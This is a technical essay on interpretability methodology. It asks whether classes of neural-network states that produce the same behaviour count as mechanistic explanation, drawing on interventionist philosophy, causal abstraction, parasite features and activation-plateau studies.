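On Woodward's minimal criterion, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A class of states can meet this criterion too easily, so it is more useful to ask whether the class is the right level of detail. *Proportionality* (2021) describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo holds that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, and more "proportional" to the effect, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

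Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, considers both causal claims true but finds the one about scarlet less informative, because it omits what would happen with other reds. A full list of shades with the pigeon's response to each would omit nothing, so it would explain the behaviour as well as the claim about redness does, only less economically. Proportionality therefore permits a coarse variable but doesn't require one. By the same reasoning, an account in terms of classes can explain a behaviour as well as one in terms of vectors, but this doesn't make the vectors the wrong level of description.

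Woodward also defines conditional irrelevance, which makes the idea of screening off precise. Applied to a network, the details of h are irrelevant to an effect E, given M, if three conditions hold. Some interventions on M change E, some interventions on the details of h change E, and no intervention on the details changes E while M stays the same. The third condition can be written as

if M(h) = M(h′), then E(h) = E(h′).

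In Woodward's example, once a gas's temperature and other large-scale variables are given, the positions and speeds of its molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour. *Autonomy generalised* extends this to partial cases, in which the higher-level facts make only some lower-level details irrelevant. Similarly, once an internal state's class is given, most of the state's other details could be irrelevant while a few directions still matter.

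### Disjunctions of unlike causes

A behavioural equivalence class contains every state that would produce the behaviour, so it is open to the objection that it is too general to explain much. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's account may recommend explanations so high-level that they are almost vacuous. Suppose a pigeon pecks when it sees a red target, but also when someone tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. The cause "a red target, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more of the conditions for pecking than "a red target" does, but it explains less about why the pigeon pecked on a given occasion.

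This is close to an older dispute about multiple realisation, the fact that physically different things can play the same role. Jerry Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" (1974) that economics can have laws about money even though coins, banknotes and cheques share no interesting physical property. Jaegwon Kim argued in "Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction" (1992) that a kind with causally dissimilar realisers is unfit for scientific laws. He compared such kinds to jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample a geologist has tested happened to be jadeite, the results do not support a generalisation about all jade, because they give no reason to expect the same of nephrite.

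Fodor's argument removes one objection to treating a class of states as a kind, because it shows that the members of a kind can vary physically. Kim's argument counts against treating the class as a kind, because its members need have nothing in common except the behaviour they lead to. Suppose a researcher studies fifty states that lead to "Rome" and finds that the same attention head uses all of them. The definition of the class gives no reason to expect that the head also uses a fifty-first. That expectation would need evidence that the members are alike in some further way.

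Woodward replies to Franklin-Hall that redness, tickling and stimulation are distinct variables, because an experimenter can set each independently. They also affect the pigeon by separate routes. A blindfold would stop it from responding to red targets but not to tickling. An account that merges the three causes into one variable cannot represent this difference.

The reply suggests examining a class by damaging components and checking whether its states are affected alike. The version of the toy network that fires for exactly one bar cannot compute its output with a single threshold unit. It needs two intermediate units, u for a vertical bar alone and v for a horizontal bar alone, with y firing if either of them does. Disabling u stops y from firing for (1, 0) but not for (0, 1). At the level of u and v, "exactly one bar" therefore combines two causes that reach y by separate routes. However,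 damage to a component whose only input is y affects both states equally.

The same grouping can therefore be a disjunction at one layer of a network and a unit at a later layer. The objection is decisive only when the routes stay separate until the output, because then nothing in the network before the output corresponds to the grouping.

A related objection is that definitions by effect make poor explanations. If a class is defined as the states that lead to "Rome", then saying that a state led to "Rome" because it belonged to the class is like saying that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe a similar mistake, the re-description fallacy. Describing a language model as predicting tokens and multiplying matrices is accurate, but it does not reveal the causal organisation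 behind a particular ability. The same objection applies to a class label unless it carries information beyond the behaviour that defines it.

### Patterns and regions

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a more favourable standard. On his view, a pattern in some data is real if some description that uses it is more efficient than listing every data point. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. Someone who tracks gliders can often predict the future of the grid with far less work than someone who calculates every cell, but will make some errors.

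By Dennett's standard, a class is real if a short rule picks out its members and knowing the class makes the network easier to predict. In the two-detector network, the rule a + b > 0.5 replaces an infinite list of states. A class would fail if no description of its members were simpler than the downstream map. But meeting this standard doesn't show that a class is mechanistic, because the arbitrary class of "high" states in the network that outputs the plain sum a + b has the same short rule.

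Neuroscientists similarly disagree over whether the units of explanation are cells or regions of activity. In "Two Views on the Cognitive Brain" (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer contrast a Sherringtonian view, which explains cognition through specific neurons and the signals they pass along their connections, with a Hopfieldian view, which explains it through movement within spaces of population activity or transformations between them. The Hopfieldian view, which Barack and Krakauer favour, treats the identities and connections of individual neurons as secondary.

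On the Sherringtonian view, a class of states can at best summarise what a circuit does, whereas on the Hopfieldian view a region of activation space can be a primary part of the explanation. The clearest case is the kind of network John Hopfield proposed in 1982, in which many starting states settle into the same stored pattern. The starting states that end in one pattern form an equivalence class, and the network's dynamics bring them together.

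The Hopfieldian view gives weaker support to behavioural equivalence classes in general. Its explanations depend on how activity moves, but a class defined by the final output doesn't specify how its members reach that output. They might converge early or remain far apart until the last step. A transformer also processes activity through a fixed number of layers instead of settling over time, so whether its states converge in a comparable way is an empirical question.

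### A definition written for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that a valid explanation in the field must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Classes of states that produce the same behaviour meet these conditions to different degrees.

A model-level explanation concerns only the network, not the larger system around it. Classes defined by the next-token distribution meet this condition, but those defined by a chatbot's final text may not, because that text also depends on how the system samples tokens from the network's probabilities and on any tools it uses.

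An ontic explanation refers to real entities in the model, whereas an epistemic one may use idealisations that merely help people understand or predict the model. For this distinction to be useful, calling a class of states "real" must mean more than that the network's weights determine which states belong to it, because the weights equally determine countless other partitions that nobody would call parts of the mechanism.

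A stricter sense can be built from another idea that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) they call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. Any small edit to such an explanation makes it less accurate or more complicated. For the network with a threshold, moving the class boundary from 0.5 to 0.6 produces wrong predictions about states that fall between the two lines. For the network that outputs the plain sum, an account that divides states into "high" and "low" works no worse with the boundary at 0.6, so the boundary is easy to vary.

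A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. A class of states at one layer can be at most one step in that chain, so the explanation would also need to show which operations put states into the class and which operations depend on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Grouping states by output establishes only behavioural faithfulness.

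Every state in the "Rome" class leads to "Rome" by definition, so a claim about the class is falsifiable only if it goes beyond this. An example is the claim that all of these states also lead to the same answer to a follow-up question.

They also adopt three criteria for when an activation pattern represents a property: it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. No state can belong to the "Rome" class by mistake, because membership requires only that the output is "Rome". Membership could still misrepresent something about the input. For example, if a class normally goes with pictures that contain a bar, a member of that class produced by a blank picture would misrepresent the picture. So a class can represent only a property that is independent of the output that defines the class.

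### Four tests

These accounts lead to four tests of whether a class is part of a network's mechanism.

| Test | A class passes when |
|---|---|
| Swap | replacing a state with another member of its class leaves later processing unchanged |
| Move | replacing a state with a member of a different class changes behaviour as the new class predicts |
| Membership | later components respond to membership itself, and not separately to different kinds of member |
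| Identification | a rule that does not consult the output picks out the members |

The swap test checks for conditional irrelevance, and the move test applies Woodward's idea that causes are things whose manipulation changes their effects. The membership test combines the mechanists' requirement that parts do something with Woodward's point about separate routes. One way to run it is to disable later components one at a time and check whether all members of the class lose the behaviour together. A negative result can mislead because networks can contain backups. Craver, Glennan and Povich note that removing one kidney may have no effect because the other compensates, though both belong to the mechanism.

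The identification test responds to the complaint about definitions by effect by requiring a rule that picks out a set's members without using the network's output. Running the rest of the network and looking at the answer therefore fails the test. A boundary in activation space can pass, even if researchers used outputs to find it, as long as it correctly classifies new states before anyone runs the later layers. Passing this test alone would not be enough, since a probe can sort states by information that the network never uses.

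The swap test is uninformative when the effect is the output that defines the class. Members of a class have the same F(h) by definition, so exchanging them cannot change the output. This holds for every function, including a network with random weights. It also holds for any effect that can be calculated from F(h), such as the most probable token when F gives the full next-token distribution.

The move test has the same weakness. If an experimenter selects a state because it leads to "Paris", inserting that state into the same context has to produce "Paris". The result is informative only if the experimenter selected the state another way, such as by a rule that has passed the identification test.

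A swap can be informative when the experimenter looks at intermediate layers, but only with a suitable measurement. Let G carry a state from the original layer to a later one, and let F₂ carry it from there to the output, so that F(h) = F₂(G(h)). (If the swap is at an earlier position in the text, G must include the later positions that it affects.) When F(h) = F(h′), it follows that

F₂(G(h)) = F₂(G(h′)).

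The two states are therefore behaviourally equivalent at the later layer too, so finding that equivalent states stay equivalent from layer to layer is not evidence of anything. The experimenter has to measure something the definition leaves open, such as whether the two states have moved closer together, or whether a particular attention head produces the same output for both. In the two-detector network, swapping (1, 0) for (1, 1) raises y's summed input from 1 to 2 but leaves y on. The two states still differ when they reach y, and the difference disappears only when y applies its threshold.

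Checking other outputs also makes the test informative if they cannot be calculated from the defining one. For example, the same swap changes z from 1 to 0. In a language model, researchers could define classes by the top token, then check whether a swap changes the probabilities of other tokens or the text that follows.

Finally, an experimenter can define a class in one prompt and test it in another. Each prompt has its own downstream map, so states that are equivalent in the first prompt may not be equivalent in the second. Suppose a model has an internal state that represents a country, and it answers questions about that country correctly. The states for France and Germany both lead to "euro" when the prompt asks for the currency, but they lead to different answers when it asks for the capital. The different answers would show that the two states are not interchangeable in general, though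 the model could still have a shared "euro" condition when it answers the currency question. Researchers who claim that a class is part of the mechanism therefore have to specify which contexts the claim covers before testing it.

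## Why a mapping from states to an algorithm is not enough

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Interpretability researchers use it to decide whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Behavioural equivalence classes pass its central test exactly, but this is not enough to show that they are mechanistic. They pass in every network, including untrained ones, and more elaborate algorithms can pass almost as easily.

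### How causal abstraction works

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the simplest kind of intervention, an experimenter replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and runs the rest of the model as usual.

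The paper's main example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The output C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂.

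One small network that carries out this algorithm takes four numbers as inputs, and two of its hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These units have equal values only when x₁ = x₂, so an observer can find B₁ by checking whether they are equal. Two more units give B₂ in the same way.

A map τ (tau) does this translation for the whole network, turning a complete network state into values for all the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω (omega), pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. For example, setting the first two hidden units to 3 and 0 corresponds to setting B₁ to 0. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

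τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i).

Constructive abstraction also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this matters because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

In practice, researchers mostly test interchange interventions, which are patches that give part of the network the value it has on another input. Suppose the base input has two matching shapes and two different faces, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. The source input begins with two different shapes, so its B₁ is 0. Copying the source's B₁ into the base run changes the algorithm's output to 1. The experimenter then copies the values of the corresponding neurons in the network and checks whether its output also changes to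 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Trained networks rarely reserve separate neurons for each variable, so distributed alignment search looks for variables spread across many neurons. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), the method learns an orthogonal matrix, which in effect rotates the activations, and matches each variable to a k-dimensional subspace. The experimenter swaps the coordinates in that subspace, reverses the rotation and runs the later layers. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the matching task, no sets of neurons played the roles of B₁ and B₂, but they found both variables after rotating the activations.

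In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) generalise the rotation to any invertible function, which they call an alignment map, φ. They note that the search adjusts φ only to make the network's final output match the algorithm's. A close match then counts as evidence that the network contains the algorithm's intermediate variables.

### An abstraction that every network has

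Two states at one layer are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their successors at the next layer are, because a state and its successor lead to the same output. This holds at the last position of a fixed prompt. It also holds when the prompt varies, if each state includes the vectors at all positions.

This is enough to construct an algorithm. Give each layer a single variable, M₁, M₂ and so on, whose value is the behavioural equivalence class of the state at that layer. M₁ depends on the input, and each later variable copies the one before it:

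input → M₁ → M₂ → … → output.

If an experimenter replaces the whole state at layer 5 with a vector c, the network produces the behaviour that defines c's class. The algorithm gives the same output when M₅ is set to that class. Every interchange of whole states therefore succeeds, and the accuracy is 100 per cent. The abstraction is constructive, because each variable has its own layer of neurons. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights.

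But the algorithm explains almost nothing. Its first arrow turns the input into the answer in one step, and the others copy the answer. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a network's input-output pairs form a two-node causal model that is an abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats behavioural evaluations, which examine only how outputs depend on inputs, as abstraction by a two-variable chain. The chain of class variables is such a chain with the output repeated at every layer.

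Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast behavioural methods with mechanistic ones, which look for the processes between input and output. They treat mediation analysis, which studies how an intermediate variable carries an effect, as abstraction by a three-variable chain. But the intermediate variable is informative only if it is more than a copy of the output.

The chain leaves out the effects of interventions, as the matching task shows. When both pairs in an input match, (B₁, B₂) = (1, 1), and when neither does, (B₁, B₂) = (0, 0). The output is 1 in both cases, so the two internal states are in the same behavioural equivalence class. If an experimenter sets B₁ to 0, the first state becomes (0, 1) and the output changes to 0, while the second state stays at (0, 0) and the output is still 1. The same intervention has different results on two members of one class, so someone who knows only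 the class cannot predict the result.

The chain of class variables avoids being wrong about this case only because it does not cover interventions on part of a state. Sutter and colleagues define ω only for network interventions that correspond to fixing some variable of the algorithm.

A mechanism therefore needs several variables with distinct roles that an experimenter can change separately. Each value of those variables can still correspond to an equivalence class of states. For example, the states with B₁ = 1 form an equivalence class defined by the comparison of the first pair, not by the downstream map to the final output.

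*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter version of the chain, in which a linear map must be able to identify the output behaviour from the state at each layer. A network can fail this condition because the classes may not be linearly separable at an early layer. Meeting the condition does not show how the network computes the behaviour.

### Rocks and recurrent networks

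Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem for physical systems in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B and A, while a rock passes through three physical states. If an observer labels the rock's first and third states A and its second state B, the rock goes through the automaton's sequence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that relabelling states afterwards does not create independent outputs, and that the moving molecules in a wall do not produce independent outputs in response to different inputs.

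This objection does not apply to behavioural equivalence classes, because a network responds differently to different inputs. The downstream map also assigns a class to every vector that an experimenter might insert, whereas Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock went through.

The condition in the philosopher David Chalmers's 1996 reply to Putnam is harder for the classes to satisfy. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise it, Chalmers described computations using automata whose states have several components, like the entries of a vector. A physical system implements such an automaton only if it divides into parts whose causal relations match those among the components. The chain of class variables treats the whole state of each layer as one unit, so it has no components to match.

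John Kolen, a computer scientist, raised a related problem for neural networks in the 1990s. Researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks by grouping nearby internal states and treating each group as one state of a machine. Under the standard definition, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that groups of nearby states can fail to meet this definition.

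Kolen's example was a network with three recurrent units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. A thousand starting states within 0.01 of a point first produced different outputs at the seventh step. By the fiftieth step, they had spread over the full range of states that the network visits. However small the groups of states used to extract a machine are, their members eventually separate, so the machine seems to behave randomly although the network is deterministic.

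In a second example, a point moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer samples its position at regular intervals and writes "l" or "r" depending on which half it is in. The sequences from points with many different speeds form a context-free language, a type that a finite automaton cannot in general recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, a more complex type. Kolen concluded that the "researcher's bias" determines whether a system counts as equivalent to a finite automaton.

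The first example is a problem for groups based on distance, but not for exact behavioural equivalence classes. If the behaviour includes all future outputs, states that eventually give different outputs are never in the same class. The second example is a problem for exact classes too, because they change when an observer divides the outputs differently.

Later work suggests that a network's states sometimes form groups during training. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that every extraction method has to divide up the state space, and that the difficulty is choosing how. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), networks trained with noise in their recurrent units developed tight clusters of states without anyone imposing the boundaries. From any point in a cluster, the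 same input symbol led to the same next cluster. One network had eight clusters, some of which were equivalent as states of an automaton, so its clusters divided the states more finely than grouping them by behaviour would.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that even algorithms with several components can be trivial to find. If φ can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that use values that arise from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do.

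| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can |
| Input-injectivity | different inputs produce different states at every layer |
| Output-surjectivity | at every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it |
| Matching order | the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer |
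| Correctness | the network solves the task |

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers almost surely meet the second assumption before training, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved a similar result for trained language models. The third assumption can fail because a language model's final layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. Suppose the algorithm's variable B₁ is assigned to the first coordinate of some layer. Countably many inputs produce only countably many states, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can give each of these states new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole state. Because different inputs produce different states, the first coordinate determines the input and therefore B₁. The other coordinates also determine the input, so swapping the first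 one loses no information about the base input.

An interchange intervention replaces the first coordinate with the one from a source input. The result mixes coordinates from two inputs, so it matches no natural state, and the construction can map it to any unused state. The first coordinate gives the source's value of B₁, and the remaining coordinates give everything else about the base. Together they determine the algorithm's answer, so the construction maps the mixture to a state from which the network gives that answer. Surjectivity guarantees that such states exist, and there are uncountably many, so every mixture can have its own.

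The state used in the proof comes from the behavioural equivalence class of the answer. The proof works because any member of that class will do, whether or not it resembles a state the network would reach on real inputs. φ combines B₁ with B₂ to determine the answer, and the later layers only turn that answer into an output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small circuit that shows how this can happen. One of its units, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. An observer can still define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This relabelling is invertible, and in every normal run B₂ correctly indicates whether the second pair matches.

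The relabelled circuit also responds to interventions as the algorithm does. If both pairs match, D₁ and D₂ are 1. To change B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1, an experimenter has to set D₁ and D₂ to 0. The output then changes to 0, as the algorithm requires, but only because the intervention wrote the new answer into the unit that the output copies. The circuit has no separate step that compares the second pair.

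### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that they can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with many layers.

The first experiment used a small network trained on the matching task. When the map was a rotation, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as if the variables were no longer there. Accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer when a reversible network was used as the map instead. The most complex maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even when the network being interpreted had random weights.

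In the language task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Of the Pythia models tested, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so the ability must have come from the maps. They also do not meet the theorem's correctness assumption, so the maps worked under wider conditions than the theorem covers.

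The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. These results suggest that the complexity of the map provides information that the accuracy score does not.

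The pattern has exceptions. The two smallest models were harder to align after full training than before it, possibly because their internal states had become too similar in direction for the map to extract the necessary information. In the matching task, no map scored much above 50 per cent for an algorithm that stored the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the object's identity seemed to be present in the network's states.

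### Restricting the maps to linear ones

One response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used linear maps to locate variables in arithmetic, game playing and factual recall. They know of no pretrained language model that represents a variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations. A search that allows only linear maps also cannot test whether the variables are represented linearly.

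Linear maps can produce false positives too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. A direction elsewhere in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map that links the two can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

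For example, suppose g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and the model makes the verb plural when another coordinate, s, is above zero. "The man" gives g = −1 and s = −1, so the verb is singular. In the new coordinates z = g and w = s − g, this state is z = −1 and w = 0. If an experimenter copies z = +1 from a sentence about a woman and leaves w at 0, converting back gives g = +1 and s = +1. The verb becomes plural, although g has no effect on the verb when the model runs normally.

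*Parasite Features* proves that this can happen more generally. An invertible linear map that passes the test exists if one direction separates the inputs by some property, another steers the output, and the groups of inputs are compact enough along the first direction relative to the margins involved. This holds even if the two directions are unrelated in the model. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

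Its experiments found such features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions gave strong control of the verb's number through the subject's gender, and was more effective than a rotation alone. The same kind of map appeared to locate a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. An interpretability benchmark had proposed this variable as a plausible part of how models add.

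Removing the two dimensions found with the map lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, compared with about 99.1 per cent when the researchers removed random pairs. The model therefore hardly needed those two dimensions for addition, although networks can compensate for missing components. The direction that separated the inputs was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, whereas a single direction could do both for genuine agreement between subject and verb.

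Restricting φ to linear maps does not affect the chain of class variables, because each variable takes up the whole state of a layer and so needs no φ. Limiting the number of dimensions would be more useful, because the claim that swapping a few dimensions transfers an entire class can be false of a network, at least before its last layers.

### Complexity and new inputs

Another response is to allow any map but penalise complexity. The training results support this, since untrained models needed more complex maps than trained ones. However, Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Researchers had the same problem with probes, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. They proposed several measures and controls but did not settle how to make this trade-off.

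A penalty on complexity would also do little to rule out parasite features, since the maps in those experiments were only slightly more complex than rotations. It would count more against the chain of class variables, because τ has to run all the remaining layers to find the class of a state. That makes the translation as complex as the part of the network it is supposed to simplify. A short rule that sorted the states correctly without running those layers would remove this complexity, and the identification test requires such a rule.

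A map can also be tested on inputs unlike those used to find it. The theorem's construction requires complete knowledge of the network's states, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. But the maps for randomly initialised models had worked on held-out test data, so an ordinary test set was not enough to rule them out.

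Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a map of any complexity establishes implementation in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they do not think every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, and their main test is whether it generalises to new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike. If the child uses the two-variable algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with a pair of arrows. An explanation that does not predict such cases has not captured the child's ability. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would behave on variants of a task.

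High accuracy on new inputs is still not enough. The maps behind the parasite features also worked on held-out examples. The chain of class variables generalises perfectly, because the downstream map gives the correct class for every state by definition. A better test is whether the algorithm predicts something that was not built into the map, such as the network's answers to a new kind of question or the effect of removing a component. In the addition experiment, the supposed carry variable failed such a test when it was removed.

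### Maps that respect what a state represents

Another proposal would admit only maps whose interventions change what the system represents. For example, if B₂ represents whether two faces match, intervening on B₂ should change the network's internal record of whether they match, not just replace the final answer. This requirement would exclude the relabelled circuit if nothing in it represented the second comparison separately.

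It is difficult to decide what a state represents because, on many philosophical accounts, this depends at least partly on the state's causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this role depends on which algorithm the system implements. If every algorithm can be mapped onto the network, a state has many possible causal roles, and they cannot be used to choose between the algorithms. An independent account of representation could avoid this circularity, but Geiger, Harding and Icard do not require one for a system to implement an algorithm.

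They suggest instead that algorithms are more likely to generalise when their variables correspond to structures native to how the system works. They do not expect one class of maps to suit every system, and think that finding the right class requires studying how systems learn. For a behavioural equivalence class, a native structure would be a grouping that the network's own processing creates or maintains, rather than one drawn by an observer. The clusters in the recurrent networks trained with noise are one example, because the networks moved whole clusters of states together.

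## Whether equivalent states lie together in activation space

The recurrent networks trained with noise kept each group of states in a tight cluster. If language models did the same with behaviourally equivalent states, each class would occupy a single region, and researchers could recognise its members by location. But a class can also consist of many separate regions whose states share only their output.

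### Linear regions

ReLU networks divide activation space into regions regardless of what they have learned. Each unit is on when its summed input is above zero and off otherwise, and as long as the same units stay on, the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. These polytopes are the network's linear regions, and a network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ of them.

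Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed polytopes as basic units of interpretability in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They gave each polytope a code of ones and zeros that records which later units are on. The code identifies both a part of activation space and a pathway through the later layers. Because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, they suggested combining neighbouring polytopes, which should compute similar functions, into larger regions. They also predicted that polytope boundaries would be densest where the meaning of the activations changes.

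Polytopes also fail to match behaviours because the output is a linear function of the state within each polytope, and linear functions are not usually constant. The output can change a lot inside one polytope and hardly at all across the boundary to the next. Each token's logit is also linear within a polytope, so the states there for which "Rome" beats every other token satisfy a set of linear inequalities and form one convex piece. If the behaviour is the top token, each class of equivalent states is therefore a union of convex pieces, with at most one per polytope, but the pieces may or may not be connected.

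Transformers have polytopes only approximately, because they use attention and usually smooth activation functions. Researchers compare a transformer's behaviour with polytopes by counting the units whose activations change sign.

### Plateaus around natural states

A more direct approach is to move an internal state and measure how much the output changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took states from an early layer of the language model GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The next-token distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they called this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural states, the distribution began to change immediately.

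Heimersheim and Mendel cautioned that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces. They also reported that plateaus were shorter in the direction of another natural state than in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because much of the difference might come from the choice of random directions.

Janiak and colleagues measured the output along the straight line between two natural states. Let A and B be the states after the first layer, at the last position of prompts p_A and p_B. The experimenter runs p_A, replaces A with a point a fraction α of the way to B, and measures

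d(α) = ‖F_{p_A}(A) − F_{p_A}(A + α(B − A))‖₂.

Here F returns the vector after the last layer, just before unembedding. They computed this distance at 50 values of α from 0 to 1 and divided it by d(1), so that every curve ends at 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" was flat near both ends and jumped in between. The curve for a sentence ending in either "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust" was nearly straight. Janiak's group concluded that the "very" and "in" states lie in different stable regions, while the "mist" and "dust" states lie in the same one.

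They then tested five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books. The median curve had a sharper jump in larger models. It was nearly straight in randomly initialised models and became sharper during training. In two-dimensional slices through three natural states of OLMo-7B, the output also varied smoothly at first, then formed patches with sharp borders as training went on. In some slices a patch seemed to split in two.

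Stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates (units that control how much of a signal passes through a layer) had opposite signs at the two ends of a path, although the output typically jumped only once. The paths probably crossed even more polytope boundaries, because this count covered only the last layer and missed gates that flipped and then flipped back. But Janiak's group did not estimate the size or number of stable regions directly.

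### How to read the curves

A straight curve is ambiguous because dividing the distances by d(1) hides whether the output changed a lot or very little. For "mist" and "dust", Janiak's group took a straight curve to mean that both states lie in one stable region, but for randomly initialised models they took it to mean that there are no stable regions. The undivided distances would show whether the outputs for "mist" and "dust" are close enough for the two states to share a region.

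The regions may also reflect the input more than the behaviour. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of prompts with very gradual curves consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with very steep curves ended in different tokens. One would expect this if the state after the first layer still depended mainly on the current token. The similarity that Janiak and colleagues describe as semantic could then partly be similarity between tokens.

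Most of their measurements began after the first layer. When they began after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found boundaries deeper in newer models. They moved along a circle through two natural states and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the speed peaked between the two states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the peak appeared across layers 16 to 19. Pairs of synthetic states with the same mean and covariance had no such peak between them.

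Janiak's group saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated states at layer 2 instead of moving them along a straight line, so the earlier result for Gemma may have depended on the method or on which Gemma model Janiak's group tested.

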